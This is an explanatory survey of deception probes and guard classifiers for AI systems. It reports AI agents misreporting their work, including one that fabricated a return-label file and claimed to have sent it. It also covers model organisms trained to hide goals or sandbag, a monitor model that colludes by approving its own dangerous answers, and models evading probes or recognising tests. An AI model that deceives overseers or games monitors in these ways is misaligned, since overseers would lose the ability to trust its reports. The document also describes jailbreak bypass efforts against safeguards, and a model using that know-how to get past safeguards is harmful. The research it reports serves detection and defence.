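Deception probes examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and judge whether the answer is honest. Developers want this check because a model that hides a goal or misreports its work may write nothing that reveals the deception. The possible adversary is the model itself, and the verifier is usually its developer or an evaluator working with the developer, because using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

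### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe estimates the probability that a token belongs to a deceptive response as

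p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is the weighted sum. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. Logistic regression is the training method that adjusts the weights until p is high on examples labelled deceptive and low on those labelled honest.

The examples should differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, describe a standard recipe:

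1. Take a simple statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. One begins with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train the probe to tell which instruction the model received.

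Leaving out the last five tokens cuts the reply off at about "The blue whale is the", before it is true or false. The probe therefore has to learn how the instruction changes the activations, rather than just how to recognise false statements.

The probe classifies a new response by averaging its scores over the response's tokens and comparing the average with a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 1% of responses in harmless chat exceed it.

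### Apollo's results on Llama

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested this approach for Apollo Research in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They used scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. These were strong results for probes trained on such simple material, but the researchers judged the probes inadequate as a robust defence.

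The false-alarm rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception, so it is a poor estimate of how often the probe would flag harmless responses that resemble deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that later work found that such probes flagged fiction and role-play.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also found a discrepancy in Apollo's released code. The described method sets the threshold using each response's average score, but the code used individual token scores pooled across all the chat responses. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

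### When the test differs from the training data

A probe can fail because a new kind of lie looks different inside the model from the lies the probe was trained on, even when nobody is trying to fool it. It can also fail because training has changed the model so that the probe misses its lies. These failures need different remedies, since better training data for the probe may fix the first but not the second.

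Role-play can easily produce the first kind. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared the characters' false answers with the same models' true answers as ordinary assistants. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe built with Apollo's method separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862.

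However, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438. The AUROC of a second probe, from Cooney and colleagues, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

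Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned to detect disobedience rather than dishonesty. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually breaks a rule as well. The researchers tested this with a prompt that asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". Eight of the nine earlier probes in their results gave higher honesty scores to the wrong answers in square brackets. The ninth did not, but its scores were reversed in other tests too.

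They then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that following instructions no longer correlated with answering truthfully. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction. This is good evidence that removing a misleading cue helps, but other cues remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but its AUROC on the character test was 0.171.

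It is debatable whether an answer given in character is a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as one if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. A developer looking for hidden goals might prefer a probe that ignores role-play, since flagging every lie told by a fictional character would produce many false alarms.

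A probe's ranking of honest and deceptive responses can also reverse between datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At one layer, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on a dataset where the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human, but 0.13 on one where the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Reversing the probe's scores would raise 0.13 to 0.87 but lower 0.84 to 0.16. A user would need labelled examples of each new kind of lie to know whether a high score indicates deception or honesty.

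Probes seem to detect deception most easily when the model is explicitly told to lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe built with Apollo's instructions on Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 in the game of convincing the user, where the model is told to deceive, and 0.374 on a dataset where the prompt only pressures the model to contradict a fact it has learned.

Some deception contains no false statement. A model asked what a hippopotamus eats might reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which is true but suggests that the hippopotamus is a predator. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) trained probes to recognise false statements and tested them on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes flagged 79–84% of lies but only 47–57% of misleading but true replies. They also flagged 18–28% of honest replies, so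 they flagged misleading replies only moderately more often than honest ones.

Training the probes on short dialogues instead of isolated statements raised detection of the misleading replies to 64–83% and cut false alarms to 5–19%. But it lowered detection of outright lies in two of the three models, from 79% to 65% in one and from 84% to 80% in the other. Berger wrote the replies in advance, so the experiment shows how probes respond to misleading text but not how often models would produce it.

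### A high AUROC and a missed lie

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents handled everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, under pressures such as a broken file or a notice from a supposed authority. Nobody told them to lie. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created its own file with the original name, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

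A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on a test of 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. The researchers counted false alarms per turn, and benchmark runs averaged 16 turns. The last column therefore gives the approximate share of innocent 16-turn runs that would contain at least one false alarm if alarms were independent.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Detection rate per run | Innocent runs with a false alarm |
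|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The detection rates are imprecise because they come from only 37 deceptive runs, of which 7 and 21 were detected in the first two rows. False alarms probably tend to cluster within a run, which would make the figures in the last column too high. Even so, a company running thousands of honest tasks a day could hardly investigate so many alarms.

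Zhang and colleagues also did not probe the models that lied. Those were Google's Gemini models, whose activations outsiders can't see, so the team fed the transcripts to a smaller open model and probed that. The result shows that a model's activations can help identify a misleading report in a transcript. It is weaker evidence that a probe can detect whether the report's author knew it was false.

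### The shortage of verified lies

Testing a lie detector requires lies with reliable labels. The most worrying case is a capable model that has acquired a goal of its own and lies to protect it, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no verified examples of this. The AgentDecept runs come closer to this case than instructed lies do, but their labels come from comparing an agent's report with the record of what happened, which doesn't establish what the agent intended.

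Researchers test deception detectors on model organisms, which are models trained to behave badly in a known way. But a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to represent the sky as green, or it may have learned the answer as a reflex. In either case, a probe that finds no lie is correct, but the test counts this as a miss.

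Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms, which are models built to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, the ordinary version of that model wrongly confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models. In a separate dataset of answers to questions about hazardous topics, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies. The quiz used to build that dataset apparently has many wrong answers marked as correct.

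To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One organism reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender if she asks. The researchers kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the belief. On unfamiliar tasks, the gender organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief 78% of the time, and those built on the older one did so 60% of the time.

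They then compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies that the original models were instructed to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest responses that pass, so guessing gives 0.5. Instead of using a probe, the third detector classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a response.

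| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still scored lies above honest answers three times in four, but its classifications were barely better than guessing. The threshold had been set on harmless chat and was evidently wrong for questions about a model's own secrets. Part of the drop is therefore a calibration problem, which a developer could reduce by setting the threshold on honest answers to similar questions.

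A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in that reasoning. This kind of selection is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

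### Evidence that probes can improve

The probes may have failed even though the activations contained the information needed to detect the lies. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on examples from each of ten test datasets, and nine of these reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. In Moustafa and colleagues' test, a probe trained on some of the false denials of hazardous knowledge detected the rest with an AUROC of about 0.95. Some of this success may come from quirks of the datasets, but it suggests that the main difficulty is finding a direction in the activations that works for many kinds of lie, including kinds absent from the probe's training data.

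Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and choices of tokens, and found that the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Replacing the general instruction to be deceptive with one about a specific behaviour, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the AUROC by 0.108 on average. That gain is somewhat inflated because they chose the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results. They recommend building specialised probes for the kinds of deception an organisation fears most, which helps only if the organisation can predict which kinds it will face.

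*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports another way to improve transfer. A language model picks out the main patterns of variation in the training activations that seem to concern deception in general, and the probe uses only these. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

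Asking the model a question before reading its activations also helps. Cooney and colleagues' probe follows each response with "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the model's yes or no. The answer may be false, but having to assess the previous message may make the lie more prominent in the activations. This probe kept more accuracy on trained lies than any other method except the one that reads the model's written reasoning. When the researchers instructed a model to keep the user's gender secret, instead of training it to do so, the follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Apollo-style probe was at chance. The follow-up probe's lower score on the trained version therefore seems to come from the training, not the subject of the lie.

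Detectors also tend to identify instructed lies more accurately in more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a model's general ability and the accuracy of each of four detectors, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may be because more capable models represent honesty more clearly. It is unknown whether the trend holds for trained lies, because all 13 models trained to lie were built from two similar models.

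Evidence conflicts on whether varied training data improves probes. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of lies (inventions, omissions and exaggerations), separately and together, and the mixture was never the best choice. But they drew only 1,000 examples from the dataset of these lies. A much larger experiment in October 2026 found steady gains from adding data.

### Detecting sabotage by agents

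For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, including deception games, misreported tool results and ordinary chats with honest or dishonest answers to follow-up questions. Almost all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on guessing what a particular model believes. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

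The researchers tested their probes on agents doing computer tasks in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents were also instructed to pursue a hidden side task the user had not requested. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", then used the difference between the two scores, which removes much of the influence of the surrounding text.

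The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the largest Qwen agent took after sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The probes also need far less computation than the language-model monitors.

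The probes' performance was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data. The strongest designs combined information from several layers and many tokens, whereas a standard linear probe reads one layer. On the largest agents, the designs mostly scored within 0.05 of each other, so data seems to have mattered at least as much as design.

These are the strongest results so far for probes as monitors, and they show that probes can transfer from simple, artificial transcripts to long tasks. But the agents were following instructions to pursue a side task, and an agent with a goal of its own might have different internal activations. The researchers also set each detector's threshold using honest steps from the test itself, and a company could not do exactly that in advance. In BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because more general questions caused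 false alarms in long runs, and a company may not know which specific question to ask.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then turned to lies that no reader of the transcript could detect. They asked model organisms whether they had a particular hidden goal. All of them denied it, but the denial was false only for organisms that had the goal. Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately failed mathematics questions. That organism may not have represented itself as having the goal when asked. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers showed it an example of its own behaviour before asking.

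This is much better than the AUROC of 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues had measured, but Hollinsworth and colleagues removed doubtful cases from their test. They kept only the lies that a reader of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not. The probe also may not have been necessary, because asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

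The eighth organism steered business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, but behaved normally towards users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. As in the role-play tests, what a model represents as true can change with the character it plays. An evaluator who questions a model in one setting may therefore miss a goal that guides its behaviour in another.

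### Training that rewards passing the check

Models optimised against a probe can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. The practical question is how often the training that companies actually do would cause this.

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team expects models adapting to evade detection to be less of a problem for probes than for monitors that read text. A model's abilities depend on its internal representations, so suppressing them tends to make it perform worse. Ordinary training also rewards outputs and puts less direct pressure on these representations. The team reports that a model in its own reinforcement-learning experiments showed surprisingly little sign of adapting to probes.

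Its broader argument for probes is that a text monitor must be both capable and trustworthy, and a company may have no model that is both. A weak monitor may accept a clever excuse, while a strong one may collude with the model it monitors. To demonstrate collusion, the team trained a model that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately but approved dangerous answers it had written itself. A linear probe has no goals that a model could appeal to, and it can use information that never appears in the text.

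The team also notes that a linear probe can read only information that the model stores in a simple form, and that it may pick up the wrong feature. A probe is fitted only to its training examples, so it lacks the broad knowledge that a text monitor built on a language model can apply to an unfamiliar case. The argument about weak pressure applies when the probe plays no part in the reward, and would be much less reassuring if a company trained a model to pass the probe.

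Another FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), used a probe to decide who reviews a model's answers during training. An expensive, reliable reviewer checks the answers that the probe flags, and a cheap reviewer who can be fooled checks the rest. In their simulation, training favoured a lie over a truthful answer about 73% of the time if the probe had missed the lie, but only 12% of the time if the probe had flagged it. The method therefore encourages honesty only if the probe catches most lies.

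When the detection rate was at least 90%, the trained models were mostly honest. At a 99% detection rate, a model with one billion parameters still gave deceptive, undetected answers 34% of the time after training, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion. At lower detection rates, the reward favoured undetected lies more strongly. A model's honesty before this training stage mattered about as much as the reward.

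False alarms depended on how well the probe's training data matched the task. When the data matched and the probe caught 90% of deceptive answers, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful ones in models above a billion parameters. When the probe had trained on a different dataset, the false alarm rate exceeded 30% for the Qwen models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it exceeded 50% at high detection rates when the probe had trained on other models' writing but was judging the model's own. Each false alarm sends an honest answer to the expensive reviewer. A cheaper version of the method penalises every flagged answer, including honest ones, and this did not noticeably increase deception.

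The experiment limited how far training could move each model from its starting point, and stronger training might give worse results. Every comparison paired one truthful answer with one deceptive answer, which is tidier than real training data. The lies contradicted information in the conversation, so the results do not cover models that conceal a goal.

### Models that suspect a test

A lie detector's detection rate in a test predicts its performance in use only if the monitored model behaves similarly in both. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might recognise the test, tell easily detected lies there and save subtler ones for real use. The measured rate would then be too high. They knew of no direct study of this problem in lie detection, although researchers have seen advanced models behave strategically in other evaluations.

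Some researchers think evasion may be easier to study in deception detection than elsewhere, because they can check objectively whether a lie escaped a detector. A team could train model organisms (models trained to lie for research) to evade a detector and measure how much its detection rate falls. It is unclear whether this training would also change the organisms' beliefs, which would make the labels that mark statements as lies unreliable.

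Test awareness is also one of the main reasons for wanting a lie detector. FAR.AI's Deception Team argues that developers can trust a model's good behaviour in an evaluation only if they can tell whether it is faking. But developers also have to use evaluations to check that the detector is reliable, and a model that recognises those evaluations could distort their results too.

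## Classifiers that guard chatbots against misuse

AI companies also use classifiers, including probes like those for deception, to stop people from using chatbots to build a chemical weapon or attack a computer network. The adversary here is the user. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. As a second check, a guard classifier scans the conversation and blocks anything that looks dangerous. People constantly attack these classifiers and sometimes beat them, but companies keep investing in them.

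### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of each kind. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and a model invents new attacks based on known ones. The developers train the classifiers on all this material and on ordinary harmless requests. To cover a new threat, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

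One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the chatbot if the estimate is too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a general bypass, meaning one method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. In over 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, which was not part of this test, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In an automated test, the chatbot refused over 95% of attacks with this version, compared with 14% without it.

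### A probe as the first stage

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that judges each answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation, so they added a first check that uses less.

In the final system, the low-compute check is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

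Each training label covers a whole exchange, which causes a problem when two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's average score over the 16 tokens ending there. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −5. A low score on the opening therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the answer later turns dangerous, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer adds a lot.

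When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The threshold can be low because the probe only escalates exchanges rather than blocking them. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. The table compares four designs. A bypass counts as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

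| Design | Computation relative to the 2025 design | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

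The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts of high-risk bypasses are small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such bypasses on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The drop in refusals is also smaller than the comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, since the 2025 design's refusal rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and retuned it.

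In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a bypass that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. Attackers found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a complete bypass of the third design during its bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that turns up no general bypass is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

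In the two-stage arrangement, the larger classifier never sees an attack that keeps the probe's score below the threshold. A low threshold makes such an attack harder. The probe and the larger classifier also tend to make different mistakes, which helps when both examine an exchange. But the evidence for the probe's accuracy comes largely from old attacks against other systems, so it does not show how well the probe alone resists someone trying to fool it.

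### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses similar probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are harder to guard against than chemical weapons, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared many probe designs with language models prompted to do the same job. The probe they chose cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

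| Test | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses: short, direct requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: requests within very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
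| Misses: requests disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token, so a few suspicious lines barely raise the average among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The chosen probe scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, which fixed the problem without expensive training on long prompts.

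Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe to block requests by itself. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would produce about 7,000 false alarms and 91 correct detections. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. They acknowledge that none of their techniques significantly reduces the success of adaptive attacks.

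### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests these safeguards by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts had found a general bypass for every system they had tested, but the effort varied widely. Of two leading systems released six months apart, one took 10 minutes to bypass for questions about biological misuse, using a publicly known method, while the other took over 7 hours and required a new method.

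Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the head of the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), contrasts about 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to The Decoder, the team needed 6 hours in 2026 to find a general bypass for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute has also announced an automated technique that produces general bypasses of the best-defended systems.

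A criminal might need more or less time than the institute's testers did. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. An outsider would have less information and risk a ban. But an outsider may be willing to work for weeks, and anyone can copy a bypass once someone publishes it.

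The cost of getting past a chatbot's safeguards varies widely between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a method that succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. A criminal group could afford that, and a skilled attacker might spend less. But attackers who can choose among models will probably try the weakest first.

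In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The strength of a company's safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them.

### What the operator controls

The company runs both the chatbot and its guard, which gives it several advantages that a university with an AI-text detector does not have.

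A chatbot company can hide its classifier's scores. An attacker who paraphrases text to evade a free AI-text detector can see how each candidate word changes the score, but a chatbot user learns only whether the system blocked the request. The user also can't practise on a private copy, because the probe reads activations that never leave the company's computers. Even when a request gets through, the user must judge whether the answer is correct. A student can easily tell whether a reworded essay still makes sense, but Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts usually can't check dangerous scientific instructions. Some bypasses also make the chatbot less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively, but they warn that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

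Query limits and account bans make it harder to search for a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Members of the institute's red team told reporters that they had sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts before one worked, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Such a search is easy to notice, and if a company banned each account after 1,000 attempts, an attacker who needed 198,000 would go through about 200 accounts. Attackers can buy accounts or spread out their queries, so bans make an attack harder but not impossible. OpenAI also applies stricter settings to accounts it considers higher-risk.

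The company can also search its logs for misuse that the guard missed. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Anthropic reports that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. Detecting misuse after the response can still interrupt a hacking campaign that takes weeks, but the user will already have any answer that was dangerous in itself.

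The company can also retrain the classifier. In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted exports of the model because Amazon researchers had reported a bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everybody and trained a new classifier. By 30 June, when the government lifted the restrictions, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. Still, Anthropic made the repair in under three weeks, whereas companies can't change the watermarks in pictures that are already online.

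### Paying with false alarms

Anthropic also reduces the harm from bypasses by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A weak bypass may then unlock only requests inside this margin, which Anthropic would have allowed if it could be sure of its classifier. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' bypass was of this kind, because less capable models could find the same software flaws.

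The retrained classifier also disrupted honest users, flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a journalist who asked "What is protein?" at the model's launch and got an answer from a less capable model. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions ran without such a switch, so up to 5% had one. That upper limit is far higher than the 0.05% for the earlier Claude model, although the 5% counts sessions and the 0.05% counts exchanges.

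In August 2026 Anthropic instead cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A company can make such adjustments because a false alarm usually means a refusal or a weaker answer. A university that wrongly accuses a student of cheating does much more harm, so it can't use as wide a safety margin.

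### Models that anyone can download

Almost all of these advantages disappear when a company publishes a model's weights. Users can run the model on their own computers without the guard, and the company can't see what they ask, ban them or withdraw a faulty version. Even a probe supplied with the model would offer little protection, because a user could delete it or study its scores. The institute says that basic methods can also cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into the model itself. Davies estimated that bypassing open-weight models takes about a fifteenth of the effort needed for closed ones.

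A business that offers an open model as an online service can guard that service, but an attacker can download the model and run it unguarded. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, might still work as a defence after the model is published. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can remove one ability without harming others.

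Guards on closed models also protect less as open models catch up. Using data on models up to October 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Even an unbeatable guard would therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by only about that long, unless the developers of open models found a way to keep the ability out of their models. The institute thinks the delay is still useful because it gives governments and companies time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws before more people have the tools to exploit them.

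## What the cases share and where they differ

A chatbot's guard and an AI-text detector are both trained classifiers, but experts need hours to beat the best guards, while a rewording service beats many detectors in one pass. The table compares the seven kinds of verifier on points that might explain such differences. Its entries for attack effort are based on attacks that researchers have tried.

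| Verifier | Property of interest | What it measures | Adversary | What the adversary sees and controls | Cost of a known attack | Best repair so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Who did the training | Gap between replayed and logged weights | Model thief or dishonest contractor | Final weights, data and the whole log | 3–5% of the computation of honest training | Commitment to the log, then replay of random intervals |
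| Text watermark | Whether a company's model wrote the text | Share of words that a key favours | Writer hiding AI use, or forger | Every word, but not the key | Replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms | Restricted access to the detector |
| Image watermark | Whether a generator made the picture | Score from a trained decoder | Faker, or somebody discrediting a real photograph | Every pixel, and often a public detector | Half a second of computing per picture | Signed statements for genuine pictures |
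| AI-text detector | Whether a machine wrote the text | Style or predictability | Student or author | Every word, and free detectors for practice | One pass through a rewording tool | Drafts and revision histories |
| Membership inference | Whether a model trained on a text | How well the model predicts the text | Developer hiding data, or dishonest accuser | Developer: data and model. Accuser: choice of evidence | Rewording the data, or presenting only flagged passages | Random canaries planted before training |
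| Deception probe | Whether a model believes what it says | Pattern in the activations | The model, if training rewards passing | Its own activations, through training | Not well established | Broader training data, and a probe kept out of the reward |
| Chatbot guard | Whether an exchange gives dangerous help | Classifier's score for the exchange | User | The prompt, and whether the system blocks it | 10 minutes to 30 hours of expert work | Query limits, bans, log searches and retraining |

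### The statistic is not the property

Most of these verifiers measure something that usually accompanies the property of interest but can occur without it. Logs from honest training replay closely, but so does a log in which the weights barely move. Chatbots use predictable words, as do people with small vocabularies. A watermark is even less closely tied to machine authorship, because the company chooses to add it and the text is still machine-written without it.

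In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests which correctly identified training items often also flagged similar items that the model had never seen. An accused developer could show these errors to a judge. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but not which of those items were in the training data.

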